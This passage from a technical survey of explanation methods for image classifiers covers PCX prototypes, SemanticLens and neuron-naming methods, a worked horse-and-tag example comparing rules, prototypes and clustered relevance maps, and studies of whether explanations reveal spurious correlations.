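- white wolves behind fences
- blur, in classes with many low-resolution images, such as "milk can" and "Windsor tie"

In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, automatic cropping had cut the heads off some soldiers, and one prototype relied on their uniforms.

The cats in cartons first appeared as a group of predictions with low likelihood, even though the network was confident in them. They received their own prototype when the researchers increased the number of components. This shows the value of examining groups of unusual predictions, but the researchers did not test whether removing the cats lowered the score for "carton". That test would be useful because Anders and colleagues found a grey border in mountain bike images that formed a clear cluster, yet editing it had little effect.

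Likelihood measures how typical a prediction is, but a typical prediction can be made for bad reasons. In the worked example, a carton that the network recognises by its watermark counts as typical. Correct predictions can also be atypical, such as those for an ostrich behind a fence or an eagle hanging in a room as an exhibit. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that once a person has inspected the prototypes, the system can validate new predictions automatically by matching them to a prototype. This is safe only if the person has recognised every bad prototype.

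### Testing the prototypes

The researchers compared prototypes built from relevances with prototypes built from activations, using 20 ImageNet classes and five measures:

- Faithfulness: remove the prototype's most relevant concepts one after another, and record how far the class score falls.
- Stability: fit the prototypes to different subsets of the data, and compare the results.
- Sparseness: measure how far a prototype concentrates on a few concepts.
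- Coverage: build one prototype for each of eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and count how many new images match the right one.
- Outlier detection: use the likelihood to separate images of those eight classes from images of five others in the same family.

Each cell of the table gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers. Higher is better throughout.

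| Measure | LRP, ε-rule | LRP, composite rule | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 12.6, 13.6, 7.5 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 98.1, 99.0, 99.0 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 21.0, 22.8, 14.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

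Relevances do clearly better than activations on coverage, where guessing would score 12.5, and on outlier detection, where it would score 50. But LRP starts from the score of one particular class, so relevances have the advantage of already containing some information about which class it is. The gain in faithfulness, which matters most for explaining the network, is small.

The composite rule counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. If Sixt and colleagues are right that such rules lose information about the class, we would expect its lower coverage. Activation prototypes spread almost evenly over all the concepts, and nearly uniform vectors always resemble each other, so their high stability is less impressive than it looks.

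The coverage test also uses whole classes in place of strategies. Telling a lynx from a leopard is a different problem from separating two strategies for recognising a carton, and nobody has the correct answers for the second problem.

### Images of an unfamiliar kind

A classifier gives an answer even for an image unlike anything in its training data. To detect such images, PCX calculates the image's likelihood under the mixture for the predicted class. Dreyer and colleagues tested this with images from unrelated collections, such as textures and street numbers, and compared PCX with three established methods. The first uses the network's highest class probability, the second (Energy) combines all its class scores, and the third (Mahalanobis) measures how far the activations are from those typical of a class. A score of 100 means the method perfectly separates the unrelated images from ordinary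 test images, and 50 is chance.

| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX did best on the birds and came second on the other two datasets. Energy's low average for birds comes mostly from EfficientNet, where it scored about 71. On the other two networks it scored about 95 and 96, still below PCX.

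These results do not test whether PCX finds several strategies, because detection used only one component per class. Unlike the other methods, PCX offers an explanation when detection fails. For example, the detector accepted a blurred picture from a collection of scenes as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because both the picture and the prototype had high relevance for blur. This revealed a fault in the classifier as well as in the detector.

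### How many strategies, and of what?

The number of components affects what a user learns. A single prototype for the class "fireboat" shows a boat spraying water, while additional prototypes also show boats that are not spraying. Using more components improved coverage and outlier detection but made the prototypes less stable. It did not significantly increase faithfulness, so users cannot rely on faithfulness to choose the number of components.

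More components also leave fewer images for each. The covariance matrix for 512 concepts has 131,328 separate values, but CUB-200 has only about 30 training photographs per species. With so few images, the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to it solves this but also influences the likelihoods. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unstable with little data. K-means is simpler and needs only the centres, but it scored 0.7 to 4.4 points lower on coverage and 1.9 to 5.2 points lower on outlier detection.

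The concepts may be ambiguous. One filter that was relevant for cartons responds to spider webs, and the researchers think it also responds to thin lines in the writing on the boxes or in the watermark. High relevance for this filter does not show which of these the network found. PCX can use other directions in a layer instead of single filters, but the researchers consider the best choice an open question. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX to networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them, and still uses filters as concepts.

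### Searching a network with words

PCX leaves people to name the concepts from example images, which takes a long time for a layer with 2,048 filters. SemanticLens automates much of this work. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second model of the CLIP type, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space:

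1. Find the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and crop each to the part that matters.
2. Turn the crops into vectors with the second model, and average them.
3. Turn a list of possible names into vectors with the same model.
4. Give the neuron the name whose vector is most similar, or no name if none is similar enough.

To correct for the similarity that any text would have to a neuron, the method subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty description. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree", 0.26 to "grass" and 0.22 to the empty description, the corrected scores are 0.08 for "palm tree" and 0.04 for "grass". A user can also type a description, such as "watermark", and see which neurons match it best.

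The researchers used SemanticLens to examine how a ResNet50 recognises oxen. Some relevant neurons matched valid features, such as curved horns, and others matched carts. Three neurons in an earlier layer matched none of the names on the list. The researchers looked at example images for these neurons and found an Indian person, a palm tree and a watermark. The paper describes SemanticLens as "operating without human input", but here the method only picked out the neurons, and a person had to identify the features.

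They then generated images with these features but no ox. When an image contained only one of a person, a palm tree or a cart, its "ox" score was easy to distinguish from those of real oxen (separation above 0.98, where 1 is perfect). With all three, separation fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the images. The surroundings therefore influence the prediction, mainly in combination.

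In a survey of 26 more classes, every class had relevant neurons for spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This finding depends on the neurons' names and relevance scores, so a wrong name could make a valid feature look spurious.

In a harder test on a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in a VGG-16 layer, which they had identified as responding to rulers, band-aids, reddish skin and similar artefacts. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with added artefacts greatly reduced the sensitivity. All 40 labels may have been correct, but the network evidently had other ways of using the same information.

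The researchers also recruited more than 218 people online to check measures of how clear a neuron's examples are, how similar two neurons are, and whether one neuron responds to several things. The measures had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. By these measures, neurons in vision transformers were less clear than those in ResNets, so a single name is less likely to be adequate for a vision transformer's neuron.

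### Checking the names

The images that activate a neuron most can suggest the wrong name. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because many of the cartons contain cats. For each strongly activating image, their method finds a similar image that activates the neuron weakly, such as a cat without a carton. It then subtracts what the two have in common:

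$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

Here $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the vectors of the two images, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose the first number in each vector is the score for "carton" and the second is the score for "cat". If the image of a cat in a carton has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the image of the cat alone has (0, 1), "cat" scores higher before the subtraction. With $\gamma$ at 1, the result is (0.6, 0), and "carton" scores higher. If the two concepts overlap, full subtraction also removes part of the correct one, so the researchers recommend a smaller $\gamma$. They report that the contrasting images led to more specific and more faithful names, including for a melanoma classifier.

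A fixed list of names may not contain the right one for a neuron. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose new names. An image generator draws five pictures for each proposal, and the neuron's average activation on them is the proposal's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes again, for ten rounds. One neuron started with the label "pool table" but turned out to respond more strongly to weightlifting.

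For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, pictures generated from LINE's name for a neuron activated that neuron more than control images 97% of the time, compared with 85–88% for three earlier methods. This test favours LINE, which chooses names by their effect on generated pictures. On real photographs, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well the photograph fitted the neuron's name averaged only 0.08, though the earlier methods did worse. A name can therefore describe what activates a neuron most but be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues found the same weakness in synthesised images.

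Other recent work replaces neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. *CFM* (2026) arranges these features from general to specific. Each specific feature stores only what distinguishes it from its parents, so the system has to add the parents' vectors back before it can name the feature sensibly. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies autoencoders to models that answer questions about images. It separates visual and textual concepts from those that combine both, and reports visual concepts up to 45% higher in quality than those from earlier autoencoder methods. PCX uses relevance to show how much the model relies on a concept for a particular answer, which a better description of the concept doesn't show.

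## The three kinds of explanation compared

The systems described so far explained different networks on different images, so their explanations are hard to compare. An invented classifier makes comparison easier because we know exactly why it gives each answer.

### A classifier with two reasons

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "horse" if it finds a rider above a horse or a tag in a corner. We run it on 240 photographs:

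| Contents | Photographs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| rider above a horse, no tag | 70 | horse |
| tag, no rider | 20 | horse |
| both | 10 | horse |
| neither | 140 | not a horse |

The 20 photographs with only a tag show horses grazing. Some of the last 140 do too, and the classifier misses those.

If the vocabulary includes "tag" and the detectors make no mistakes, ILP can recover the classifier exactly:

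```
horse(I) :- contains(I, R), isa(R, rider),
            contains(I, H), isa(H, horse), top_of(R, H).
horse(I) :- contains(I, T), isa(T, tag), in_corner(T).
```

The first rule covers 80 photographs and the second covers 30, with 10 in common. The negative examples have to include a rider standing beside a horse, or the simpler condition "contains a rider" would fit just as well.

Without "tag" in the vocabulary, nobody can write the second rule. The first still covers 80 of the 100 photographs labelled "horse", so fidelity on those 100 falls from 100% to 80%. On all 240 photographs it falls only to 92%, and adding 760 photographs of cars and furniture raises it to 98%. A fidelity score can therefore be high only because most of the test images are easy. Aleph might also restore fidelity to 100% by memorising the 20 grazing horses individually.

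Those 20 photographs are the most useful result of the exercise. Anyone who compared them would soon notice the tags, and could add "tag" to the vocabulary and run ILP again. But this works only if the user looks at the images the rules fail to cover, instead of just reporting the score.

### The same classifier in prototypes

Suppose MMD-critic chooses prototypes from the 100 photographs labelled "horse", of which 80 show a ridden horse and 20 show a grazing one. The tag is small, so we ignore it and give two photographs a similarity of 1 if both show ridden horses or both show grazing ones, and 0 otherwise.

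| Prototypes | Score |
|---|---|
| two ridden | 0.60 |
| one ridden, one grazing | 0.50 |
| three ridden | 0.60 |
| two ridden, one grazing | 0.64 |

If a user asks for two prototypes, both show ridden horses and neither reveals the second strategy. That strategy appears when the user asks for a third prototype, which shows a grazing horse with a tag in the corner.

The classifier gives its answer in that photograph only because of the tag. One of the ridden horses might also have a tag, since 10 of the 80 do, but the classifier would give the same answer there without it. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two cases. Most people would conclude that the classifier recognises horses with or without riders, although it misses every grazing horse that has no tag.

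PCX would do better because it groups photographs by the relevance of concepts. Its prototype for the grazing horses would include a heatmap highlighting the tag.

### The same classifier in relevance maps

For SpRAy, suppose that each relevance map has five cells, one for the middle of the photograph and one for each corner, and that the relevance in each map adds up to 10. A photograph with only a rider has all 10 in the middle, one with only a tag has all 10 in a corner, and one with both has 5 in the middle and 5 in a corner.

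If the tag is always in the bottom left corner, there are only three different maps. SpRAy links the map for each of the 100 photographs to its five nearest neighbours. Each map has at least nine identical ones, so it is linked only to those, and the maps form three groups of 70, 20 and 10 with no links between them. The user finds the tag at once, but has to work out that the third group combines the other two strategies.

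Now suppose the tag appears equally often in all four corners. The 20 tag-only maps split into four sets of five. Two maps with tags in different corners are at a distance of

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$$

which is also the distance between a tag-only map and a rider-only map. A map with both features and the tag in the same corner is much closer, at 7.1. Since each tag-only map has just four identical ones, its fifth link goes to one of those mixed maps, and the tag no longer forms a separate group. Something similar, though milder, happened with the real horse classifier, whose source tags SpRAy divided between upright and wide photographs.

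Clustering the relevance of filters instead of pixels would bring back the three groups.

### Removing the tag

Whichever explanation raises the suspicion that the classifier relies on the tag, editing the photographs can confirm it. Removing the tag changes the classifier's answer for the 20 photographs of grazing horses, but not for the 10 that also have a rider. A tester who tried only those 10 would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the tag. Adding a tag to the 140 other photographs shows that it does, since the classifier then labels all of them "horse".

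This kind of redundancy may also explain why masking the filters in CoReX's teapot rules did not change the network's answers. Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it in those images, and adding it to images where it does not belong tests whether it can be enough by itself.

### Side by side

The table shows the usual form of each family. Some systems do not fit entirely within one family. CoReX learns its rules from relevance, PCX chooses its prototypes by relevance, and ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to compute the answer.

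| | Logical rules | Prototypes | Clustered relevance maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is summarised | the model's answers on a collection | typical members of a class, or inputs with a high class score | the evidence for the model's answers on a collection |
| Vocabulary | named concepts and relations, or numbered filters | whole images or parts of images | pixels or filters |
| Several strategies? | yes, though one strategy may need several rules | only with several prototypes, which may differ just in appearance | yes, if they differ in position or in filters |
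| Relations? | yes | visible in the image, but not marked as mattering | no |
| What a person supplies | concepts and relations, or names for filters | a measure of similarity and usually the number of prototypes | a relevance method, often the number of groups, and names for them |
| How to check it | fidelity on new images; changing one concept or relation | predicting the model's answers from the prototypes; deleting a prototype that the model uses | adding and removing the feature |

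An explanation's vocabulary matters most when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* argues that global methods that test chosen concepts can only measure effects somebody already expects. Its framework therefore searches for artefacts with SpRAy first, then uses named concepts to model the ones it finds. Prototypes avoid this problem, but people may judge similarity differently from the network.

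### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected tag?

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help someone detect a spurious correlation without knowing what to look for. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artefact (a text tag, stripes or background blur) to the images of one class.

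To check that a network had learned to rely on the artefact, they added the artefact to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as "spurious" if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the artefact's class. In a "normal" network, the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- heatmaps from four methods based on gradients
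- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user names
- influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction

They did not test logical rules, prototypes, SpRAy or LRP, so their results bear on the three families only indirectly.

The visual similarity of the heatmaps was scored on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives three of the comparisons for the text tag, with the score for hands first and dogs second.

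| Method | Spurious model, tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | Spurious and normal models compared on untagged images | Normal model, tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.46, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.81 |

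The first column is encouraging because the heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it. But the last column shows that, for dogs, the maps of models that ignored the tag looked almost as much like a map of the tag alone as the maps of models that relied on it. If LRP maps behave the same way, SpRAy could find a neat cluster of tags in a classifier that does not use them, much as it found the grey border on ImageNet's mountain bikes. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

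The middle column represents a user who sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault, but most of these similarities are weak by their scale, so the two models' maps differed. That difference could be a warning sign or just the ordinary variation between two separately trained networks. To tell which, we would need the same figure for pairs of normal models. SpRAy also differs from this user because it processes every image in the class, including any tagged ones.

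When the researchers tested for them by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models, though this does not prove that there is none. Testing only those concepts has the same problem as using rules without "tag" in their vocabulary. Influence functions worked only if the user started from a tagged image. More of the top-ranked training images then had tags too.

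### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
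|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning.

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating for the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these drops as statistically significant. Influence functions also lowered the rating for the normal model, so they may only have made people more cautious overall. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the normal model at 4, which suggests that they raised some justified suspicion. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and many people who give that rating would probably still accept a faulty model.

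### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measures. For a simple task, they built an ideal heatmap method that always marked the right feature and another that returned only noise. The ideal method scored 1.000 on the measure for a known artefact and the noise scored 0.965, so a high score does not show that a heatmap is good.

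Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier, which classifies each explanation as coming from a spurious or a normal model. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would score 50%, and the noise scored 51%.

On images of simple shapes, the second classifier was right in these percentages of cases:

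| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80 | 83 | 72 |
| Influential training images | 89 | 88 | 80 |
| Concepts | 72 | 71 | 74 |

It did well even on some explanations of images without the artefact. It was right 84–90% of the time on heatmaps of such images from the artefact's own class. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about a model's faults that people cannot see.

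However, the second classifier had an advantage over the participants without a warning, because it had learned from labelled examples of the artefact it had to detect. SpRAy has no such labels. The experiment shows that the traces exist, but not that anyone could recognise them without having seen that artefact before.

### Rival rule sets with the same fidelity

Finzel and colleagues call similar outputs a precondition for a faithful explanation. But many different rule sets can meet it on the same collection.

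Suppose all 30 tagged photographs in the invented example come from one riding school and show its white fence, and no other photograph shows a fence. There are now three yes-or-no features (rider above a horse, tag and fence), which can combine in eight ways. Only four of these combinations occur in the collection:

| Rider | Tag | Fence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | horse |
| no | yes | yes | horse |
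| yes | yes | yes | horse |
| no | no | no | not a horse |

To reach a fidelity of 100%, a rule set has to give the right label for these four combinations, but it can give either label for each of the other four. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 different classifiers, all with perfect fidelity. In general, with $n$ yes-or-no features and $m$ combinations in the data, the number is

$$2^{\,2^n - m}$$

With ten features and 100 combinations, it has 279 digits.

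Three of the 16 are simple enough for ILP to find: "rider or tag", "rider or fence", and "rider, or tag and fence together". They describe quite different classifiers, and only new combinations can separate them:

| New photograph without a rider | Rider or tag | Rider or fence | Rider, or tag and fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| tag, no fence | horse | not a horse | not a horse |
| fence, no tag | not a horse | horse | not a horse |

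Testing on more photographs from the same sources would not help, because they would contain the same four combinations. Preferring shorter rules eliminates the third rule but cannot decide between the first two. If the vocabulary includes "fence" but not "tag", ILP will return "rider or fence" with perfect fidelity.

Rule sets can differ even more when their fidelity is imperfect. If two rule sets each have 98% fidelity on the same 1,000 images, each differs from the model on 20 of them. If the two groups of 20 don't overlap, the rule sets differ from each other on 40 images.

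Relevance maps can provide evidence that is missing from a model's outputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that SpRAy can distinguish classifiers that behave differently even when their predictions look the same. If the maps are reliable, those for the riding-school photographs would mark the tag and not the fence.

### A guarantee for sets of features

Aleph and SpRAy do not guarantee that the explanation they return is close to the best one of its kind. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) presents a method with this guarantee, but for a much simpler kind of explanation, a small set of features that largely determines the classifier's outputs.

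They measure how good a set $K$ is by its global relevance:

$$\text{relevance}(K) = P\big[f(x) = f(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a random input, and $z$ is another random input with the same values as $x$ for the features in $K$. We measure how often the classifier gives the same answer for $x$ and $z$.

In the invented collection, a third of the 240 photographs have a rider above a horse and an eighth have a tag. These two features are independent, since a third of an eighth of 240 is 10, the number of photographs with both. Suppose we draw "fence" independently too. The results are:

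| Features kept | Global relevance |
|---|---|
| none | 51.4% |
| tag | 61.1% |
| rider | 85.4% |
| rider and fence | 85.4% |
| rider and tag | 100% |

Images with a rider are always labelled "horse", so two of them always get the same label. Among the other images, one in eight has a tag, so two of them get the same label with probability (1/8)² + (7/8)², or 78.1%. The figure for "rider" is the average of 100% and 78.1%, with weights of one third and two thirds, or 85.4%.

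This is lower than the 92% fidelity of the rule "horse if there is a rider". For an image without a rider, the rule predicts "not a horse", which is right seven times out of eight. Global relevance instead compares two images without a rider, and they differ whenever exactly one has a tag.

The method can separate the effect of the tag from that of the fence, even though the two always occur together in the photographs. It samples each feature separately, so it also tests the classifier on a tag without a fence. With tabular data, this only requires changing an entry, but with photographs, somebody would have to edit or generate the images.

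The result is also less informative than a rule, because "rider and tag" would get 100% whether the classifier needs both features or either one is enough.

### How the search works

Koriche and Bounia count the classifier's two answers as +1 and −1. For each combination of values of the features in $K$, they take the classifier's average answer, which is close to +1 or −1 if those features settle the matter and close to 0 if they do not. If $W$ is the mean of the squares of these averages, the error, which is one minus the global relevance, is

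$$\text{err}(K) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - W)$$

For "rider", the average answer is 1 with a rider and −3/4 without. So $W$ is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 9/16 = 0.708, and the error is 0.146, which matches the 85.4% in the table.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Query the classifier on many generated inputs, and use its answers to estimate the largest terms of its Fourier expansion. This writes the classifier as a sum of simple functions, each of which depends on particular features.
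2. Discard the features that contribute little to the terms with at most $k$ features, where $k$ is the size limit that the user has set.
3. Try every set of up to $k$ of the remaining features, and return the one with the largest estimated $W$.

The researchers prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the set it returns satisfies

$$\text{err}(K) \le \min_{|K'| \le k} \text{err}(K') + \varepsilon$$

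The user chooses $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, and smaller values need more queries. The proof assumes that the classifier has two classes, that each feature has a limited number of possible values, that the features are independent, and that the user can query the classifier on any combination of feature values.

The new method can find features that matter only together. Suppose a classifier answers +1 when two yes-or-no features are equal and −1 when they differ. If both values are equally common, knowing only one feature doesn't help predict the answer, so greedy search has no basis for picking either one first. On artificial classifiers designed to cause this problem, greedy search stopped with an error of 1/4 in 28 of 30 runs with a limit of three or more features, while the new method reached zero error every time.

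### How much the guarantee is worth

The advantage was much smaller on real data. Koriche and Bounia trained small networks on nine tables with 8 to 20 features, each reduced to a yes-or-no question. Their method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy search, but greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest possible. Greedy search took a fraction of a second, while their method took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features on the datasets for which the main results give times.

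The guarantee was very loose in these experiments because the researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.35. On COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the best set of three features had an error of 0.138. The guarantee would have allowed an error of 0.488, and the highest possible error is 0.5. The researchers also used a hundredth of the queries that the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover the good results, though they are evidence that the method works in practice. With about 60 features, the method took several hours, and the second step eliminated every feature.

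The COMPAS result also shows the effect of assuming that features are independent. The three features were whether the defendant was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. Drawing these separately produces people who are both over 31 and under 25. Because 31 is the median age in the data, roughly half of the generated people under 25 are also over 31. The error of 0.138 therefore applies to a population that includes impossible people, and the error on real defendants could be higher or lower. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that real features depend on each other and leave the extension to such data as an open problem.
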